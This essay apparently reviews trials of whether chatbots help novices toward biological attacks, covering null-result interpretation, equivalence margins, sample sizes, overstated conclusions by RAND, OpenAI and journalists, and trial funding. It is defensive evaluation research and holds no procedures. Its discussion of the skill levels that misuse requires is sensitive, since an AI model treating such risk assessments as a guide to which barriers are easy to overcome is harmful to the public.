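Shortly before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people overrate tacit knowledge as a defence. They object that the term covers very different things, including expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge that exists only in a team's shared habits. A chatbot could plausibly supply much of the expert judgement but little of the physical skill.

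They think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to carry out a procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, and that many procedures can succeed despite a fair number of mistakes.

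Jia and colleagues argue that these skills are within ordinary people's reach, citing the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year. These figures show that many people learn laboratory skills, but students usually have teachers and can ask for help, while an attacker working alone might have no one to ask.

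The Active Site trial is more relevant because its participants taught themselves. More than half of the internet arm mastered cell culture, a task that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, which supports the view that basic skills are easy to pick up. Only 12% produced the virus, and fewer than 7% completed the whole core sequence, which suggests that the barrier remains substantial. But eight weeks of half-days is near the short end of the time Jia and colleagues allow for learning to run a procedure, so the low success rates do not refute them. The virologists, who know the work best, expected more than four times as many unaided novices to succeed as did, which is a reason for caution about expert opinion on this question.

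Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, so people may learn some physical skills by watching. Both arms had access to YouTube, which helps explain the small difference between them.

Natural aptitude seems to have mattered too. Each additional standard deviation on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with nearly double the odds of success at cell culture, while earlier laboratory experience made no clear difference. However, the researchers gave the test only at the end, to 127 people. They had also deliberately recruited people with little experience, so the trial could not show how much extended training would help. If the pattern is real, a capable person without training may be more dangerous than the average novice, whom the trial was designed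 to study.

### What newer models might change

If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, better models could solve that part. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the logs, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. The second improvement matters for novices, who often don't know what information to give. Benchmark results are consistent with this. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have recently improved most on difficult tasks, which in theory are relevant to real-world risks.

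By a rough calculation, better advice on choosing materials might have raised the risk ratio for cloning from 0.85 to about 1.75. If all 60 people in the model arm who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the arm, compared with 18% of the internet arm. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose wrongly were probably less skilled than those who chose correctly. The effect on the full sequence could also have been much smaller, because many of the people who completed the cloning task would have failed at virus production.

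After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only slow change. They predicted that 7% of the model arm would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis came out, so they did not know how many of the failures had begun with a wrong choice.

Better answers from a model do not guarantee that novices will ask for them, believe them or follow them, so only another trial can show whether improved models help novices more. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study as models improve. With a success rate near 7% in the internet arm, a repeat of the same size would again miss most moderate effects on the full sequence. The researchers could plan separate endpoints for choosing the right materials and completing the laboratory work, and code them the same way in both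 arms. To measure practical skill fairly, they could also give every participant the correct materials and method after the first stage, whatever the participant had chosen.

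## Reading a result that shows no difference

A null result may mean that the model made no difference, or that the trial was too small or too noisy to detect the difference it made. The RAND, OpenAI and Active Site trials all produced null results in their main analyses, and many readers took them to mean that the models did not help.

A null result is more reassuring when the trial had more power to detect an effect. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 25% chance that a model doubles novices' odds of success and a 75% chance that it has no effect. The Active Site trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, so it would produce a null result about 64% of the time if the model had that effect and 95% of the time if it had none. A null result should lower the team's estimate from 25% to about 18%. If the trial had had 80% power, a null result should have lowered it to about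 7%.

### Fixing a margin in advance

Medical researchers often want to show that two treatments, such as a generic drug and the original, are about equally good. ICH E9 calls it inappropriate to conclude equivalence from a non-significant difference. Instead, the researchers fix an equivalence margin before the trial, the largest difference they would still consider unimportant. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. For most generic drugs, American regulators require the 90% interval for the ratio of drug levels in the blood to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

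A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than the margin. A safety team also needs only a one-sided test, because it is concerned only with whether a chatbot makes attackers more competent. The team would set the largest tolerable uplift and check whether the upper end of the interval falls below it.

Drug regulators have used this method for harms. In 2008, after evidence that a popular diabetes drug might cause heart attacks, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in heart attacks, strokes and similar events before approval. If the confidence interval still included a 30% increase, the company generally had to rule that out in a further trial after approval. AI developers could do the same, with a loose margin for release and a tighter one for a follow-up trial.

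A margin also lets researchers separate whether a chatbot helps from whether it helps enough to matter, which a significance test does not. In the bicycle-wheel trial, the interval for the chatbot's benefit ran from 6 to 34 percentage points. The chatbot clearly helped, but if the researchers had decided beforehand that only a gain above 40 points mattered, they could also have called its help tolerable. A null result with an interval from −20 to +50 points would not have ruled out a gain above 40.

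None of the three main trials had an equivalence margin. Hong and colleagues describe theirs as a superiority trial, designed to show that a treatment works. Whether its result is reassuring depends on the margin the reader chooses. For the full sequence of core tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between the arms includes gains of up to about seven percentage points. It excludes both the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had expected and the 15 points that the METR essay gives as an example of a larger uplift. But only 6.6% of the internet arm succeeded, so a gain of seven points would more than double the success rate.

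The choice of margin matters just as much for the 2024 experiments. RAND's interval ended at +0.80 points, so it would have excluded a margin of one point but not one of half a point. Readers can make such comparisons now, but a comparison is weak evidence when the margin is picked after seeing the interval, for the same reason that a result is weak evidence when the endpoint is picked after seeing the data.

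Equivalence trials also require more discipline, because carelessness usually makes the arms more alike. For example, people in the model arm may ignore the chatbot, or people in the internet arm may secretly use one. This hurts researchers who hope to find an effect, as in an ordinary trial, but helps those who want to show equivalence. ICH E9 therefore warns that counting everyone in their assigned arm, normally the cautious choice, is generally not cautious in an equivalence trial. Researchers should also analyse only the people who followed the rules, and claim equivalence only if both analyses support it.

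### Ruling out a doubling

Suppose researchers want to repeat the Active Site trial and rule out a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. They choose a one-sided test at the 5% level and want an 80% chance of ruling out the doubling if the model has no effect. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the risk ratio because estimates of the logarithm follow a bell curve more closely than estimates of the ratio itself.

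1. The margin is a risk ratio of 2, and ln 2 is 0.693. If the model has no effect, the true ratio is 1, and ln 1 is zero. The truth therefore lies 0.693 below the margin.

2. With n people in each arm and a success rate p in both, the standard error of the logarithm is √(2(1 − p)/(np)). For p = 0.066, this is √(2 × 0.934/(0.066n)), or √(28.3/n).

3. The upper end of the interval lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. The estimate itself varies, so the researchers need another 0.84 standard errors to succeed 80% of the time. The distance to the margin must therefore be 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.485 standard errors.

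4. The standard error can be at most 0.693/2.485, or 0.279. Setting √(28.3/n) equal to 0.279 gives n = 28.3/0.0778, or about 360 people in each arm.

In a trial of that size, about 24 successes would be expected in each arm. The Active Site trial had nine in both arms together. The upper limit for this one-sided test is a risk ratio of about 2.2, calculated by the method Hong and colleagues used for their intervals, so their trial narrowly failed to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

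The number of people needed depends heavily on the margin and on how many succeed without the model.

| Risk ratio to rule out | People per arm if 6.6% succeed unaided | People per arm if 30% succeed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 25 |
| 2 | 360 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 1,060 | 175 |
| 1.3 | 2,540 | 420 |

The trial would need far fewer participants if the task were easier or the time limit longer, but the result would then apply to an easier task.

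These figures assume that the model has no effect, which is optimistic. If it raised the success rate by 30%, ruling out a doubling would take about 830 people in each arm, because the true effect would be closer to the margin.

Researchers could reduce the sample to about 175 people per arm by defining the margin as a fixed gain of 6.6 percentage points. But that gain is a doubling only if the unaided success rate is 6.6%. That estimate comes from five successes among 76 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. If it were 3%, a gain of 6.6 points would more than triple it.

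The equivalence trial needs only slightly more people than the 320 per arm required to detect a doubling of the odds. One trial could therefore test for both danger and safety, if the researchers set the equivalence margin in advance. Choosing the margin is harder than recruiting the extra people, because someone has to decide publicly how much help to a would-be attacker is acceptable.

### RAND's wording

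Mouton and colleagues described their result with varying caution. Most narrowly, they reported that experts' ratings of plans made with and without a chatbot were statistically indistinguishable. In a summary, they wrote that the models "did not measurably change" the operational risk. In their key findings they went further, writing that planning a biological attack lay beyond what the models could assist with. They added that they had not measured how far beyond it lies, "only that it does."

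Twelve teams could not establish that. The researchers also checked the chat logs and found no critical information that gave teams with a chatbot a meaningful advantage. This is useful separate evidence, but it depends on their own judgement of what would have helped, and one of the two models often refused to answer. Their closing caveat, that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", is much better supported. They also acknowledged that the sample was small and that they had not tested models without safeguards.

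When RAND described its preliminary findings to newsletter readers in 2023, it wrote that it remained to be seen whether the models added to the threat from information already online. In the issue announcing the final results, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND wrote that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", and that this suggested they "do not increase the operational risk". RAND did not mention the sample size in that issue, and its only caveat was that the technology would keep developing.

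Mouton similarly warned, in a comment that DailyAI reported, that the failure of today's models to close the knowledge gap did not mean future ones would fail too. The warning is sensible, but it treats the finding about current models as settled, when that finding might have been wrong from the start.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI was more careful, and its headline claim was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. But the experiment did not support the upper limit that "at most" implies. The interval for the experts' gain could extend to more than twice the estimate. OpenAI also acknowledges that a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects, so the trial could have missed a large effect and can't show that the effect is mild.

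OpenAI stated its other caveats prominently. Its opening summary called the uplift inconclusive and the finding a starting point. The company also warned that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that the study had not tested whether participants could build one. OpenAI's interpretation that the model may help experts fits the data better than its headline does.

### How others retold the results

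Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their findings. He quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor, and objects that the experiment tested only the ability to write a plan. He makes a similar objection to OpenAI's phrase "biological threat creation", because OpenAI's participants only looked up information. He credits both reports with acknowledging their limitations but recommends treating them as guides for future research rather than definitive answers.

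Walsh also doubts that the results apply to other chatbots and scenarios. RAND did not name its models, so nobody can compare its results with those for a model of known ability. He thinks RAND's open-ended task generalises better than OpenAI's, though it needed many more experts to judge the plans. He describes OpenAI's test a little unfairly as a single scenario, since its five tasks involved different biological agents. He also says both studies concluded that a chatbot gave users no advantage, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

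Journalists mostly repeated the organisations' own summaries. Anders (2024) kept the words "at most" in the article, but the headline, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, presented an inconclusive result as a small, definite effect on making weapons. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* made more errors, reporting the 0.88 points as an "8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon" and implying that all participants with GPT-4 had the version without refusals, which only the experts had. But Gizmodo was sceptical of OpenAI's motives, and suggested that the company wanted to ease policymakers' concerns.

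Some specialists also dropped the uncertainty. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* summarized the experiment as suggesting that existing models don't make planning easier. OpenAI wrote that Mouton and colleagues had concluded that language models do not increase access to information, although RAND's experts had scored the viability of plans. Peppin and colleagues later based their policy conclusion that current models posed no immediate biological risk partly on such experiments.

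At least one article exaggerated in the other direction. *AI Ramps Up Threat of Low Cost Biological Weapons* cited RAND's exercise as evidence that AI could make such weapons significantly easier to develop. It also claimed that AI's guidance could lower the cost to $100,000. In RAND's final report, that figure is what a university laboratory might spend to recreate a dangerous virus, unrelated to AI.

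RAND and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI are mainly responsible for overreading the 2024 null results. Journalists made mistakes too, but the most reassuring claims came from the organisations that ran the experiments.

### Reactions to the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues acknowledged that their trial was underpowered, and wrote in their discussion that low success rates limited what it could show. But their abstract concludes that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. "We did not detect a substantial increase" would have been more accurate, since the planned analysis was compatible with a risk ratio of up to 2.62.

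They also overread a result in the other direction. In their discussion, they claim that access to a model improved performance in cell culture, although the planned comparison of success rates narrowly missed significance.

The METR essay, whose author helped run the trial, says more carefully that AI "did not produce a significant effect" on success across the core tasks. He regards the result as evidence that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. This is reasonable as a modest revision, since the trial ruled out the very large gains that some experts had expected. He also warns that one trial cannot replace other safety tests, because it covers only one kind of threat.

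Others debated why the models had failed to help novices before anyone had established that they had failed. The earlier argument over tacit knowledge assumed this failure, as did Rodriguez and colleagues, who set out to explain "why the LLMs failed to uplift novice participants". Their work on the models' wrong advice is valuable whether or not the models failed. But the trial's data are also compatible with the models having helped novices substantially, though less than they would have with better advice.

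### The costs of the two errors

Drug regulators guard most strictly against false positives. If a useless drug passes its trial by chance, patients pay for it, suffer its side effects and may miss a better treatment. A false negative keeps a useful drug off the market, which also harms patients, but the company can try again with a larger trial. In an uplift trial, a false negative is the worse error because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

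Let A be the loss from adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the loss from leaving them out when the model is dangerous. The developer should add safeguards if the probability of danger is greater than A/(A + M). If M is ten times A, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If M is 20 times A, it falls to about 5%.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success rate. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial implies a roughly 7% probability that the mid-2025 models did this on the core tasks. A developer that considers missing a danger 20 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards should therefore add them, while one that considers it ten times as bad should not. A p-value can't settle which developer has the right ratio. A catastrophe that killed many thousands of people would justify a ratio far higher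 than 20, but even a model that doubles novices' success would rarely lead to one.

False alarms still matter because safeguards can refuse legitimate scientific questions. The METR essay predicts that such refusals will do more harm as AI becomes more useful in research. Anders reports that AI could also help scientists develop antibodies against viruses, so excessive restrictions might weaken the defence against an attack. If a safety team warns about every model, people may also ignore its warning about a dangerous one.

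Positive results deserve the same scrutiny as null ones. The fourfold gain in accuracy in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* rests largely on ten people and is not evidence about laboratory work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Without a comparison group, such examples can't show how much of the help people could have found elsewhere.

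When missing a real uplift would do more harm than a false alarm, researchers can require less evidence for precautions than for scientific claims. They may be right both to tell a developer to strengthen its safeguards because a twofold uplift remains plausible, and to tell the public that they haven't established any uplift.

### How long a null result lasts

A null result applies to the models in the trial and, at best, to weaker ones. In January 2024, RAND published its final results on chatbots from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI published an experiment that used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. According to the METR essay, developers launched four new frontier models while that trial was running.

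Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that they did not know whether attack planning was just beyond the models' abilities or would always remain so. Brent and McKelvey, also at RAND, reached their much more alarming conclusion a year later. The two publications don't necessarily contradict each other, because the models had improved, but the first tested products that are now obsolete and so is poor evidence about current AI. Similarly, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that held back novices in 2025.

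A positive result stays valid longer than one that shows no difference. If a model gives novices substantial uplift, its successors probably will too, unless the developer removes the relevant knowledge or adds effective safeguards. A developer can therefore keep using an old positive result to justify protections, but it needs new evidence each time it wants to claim that a more capable model is safe.

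The METR essay proposes a regular series of large trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later. Developers would still run benchmarks on every model, and the trials would check whether benchmark scores predict what people can do. If developers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out. This seems more realistic than a laboratory trial before every release, since companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. But with two trials a year, researchers would need several years to learn how closely benchmark scores track uplift.

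The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The essay compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for a broader biology one. Benchmarks are cheap to reuse, but models surpass the experts' scores on most of them within months, so developers have to keep paying for new ones. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 360 people in each arm would cost about $9 million, but the actual cost should be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

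The author considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, especially people who can run the operations of a complicated trial. He thinks preparation could be faster now that one team has learned how to do it. He also argues that adding another model is easy once researchers have recruited participants. That is true if participants may use several models freely, as they did at Active Site, but comparing models would require a separate arm for each, large enough to measure the difference.

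His proposal depends on releases being at least partly reversible. A developer that keeps control of a model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds uplift. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. The argument fails if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because the developer cannot recall the copies. It also fails if the next trial is too far away or the possible harm before then is too great.

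Even a developer that controls its model can't completely reverse a release, because it can't take back advice that someone has already saved. Safeguards should therefore be ready before a trial shows that they are necessary. The author also recommends this because filters for dangerous content probably take months to build, and developers can use early deployment to reduce the number of harmless questions the filters block.

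### Who paid and who could check

RAND paid for its experiment from donations and its own operating income, and AI companies provided access to the models. RAND withheld the models' names to keep readers from drawing conclusions about particular products. Three of the four people whom Mouton and colleagues thank for peer review or detailed feedback held positions at RAND. Outsiders can recalculate the main result from the published team scores, but they can't judge the plans or repeat the experiment with the same models.

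OpenAI tested its own product and published the result itself. It offers data for download, so an outsider could check the statistics against participants' scores. But without the tasks and rubrics, the outsider would have to trust that a score of 8 means what OpenAI and its contractor, Gryphon Scientific, claim.

The Active Site researchers published more of their work, including their preregistration, analysis plan, code and the program that assigned people to arms. Rodriguez's team checked the original coding against participants' chat logs and notebooks and identified errors that nobody could have found from the published success rates alone. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation helped pay for the trial.

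Walsh points out that testers' independence can conflict with their access to models. If a company pays for a test of its own model, people will suspect a conflict of interest. If the money goes to a university or non-profit, its researchers may not get unreleased models or versions that don't refuse requests, and a trial of the public version could miss the danger. He looked to the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology for help with standards, but noted in 2024 that it faced budget cuts and could not match AI companies' salaries.

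The METR essay suggests that companies could pool money for the trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Pooling would make researchers less dependent on any one developer, though the industry would still have an interest in reassuring results. Developers could reduce that problem by committing beforehand to give the researchers access and let them publish the main result, whatever it is.
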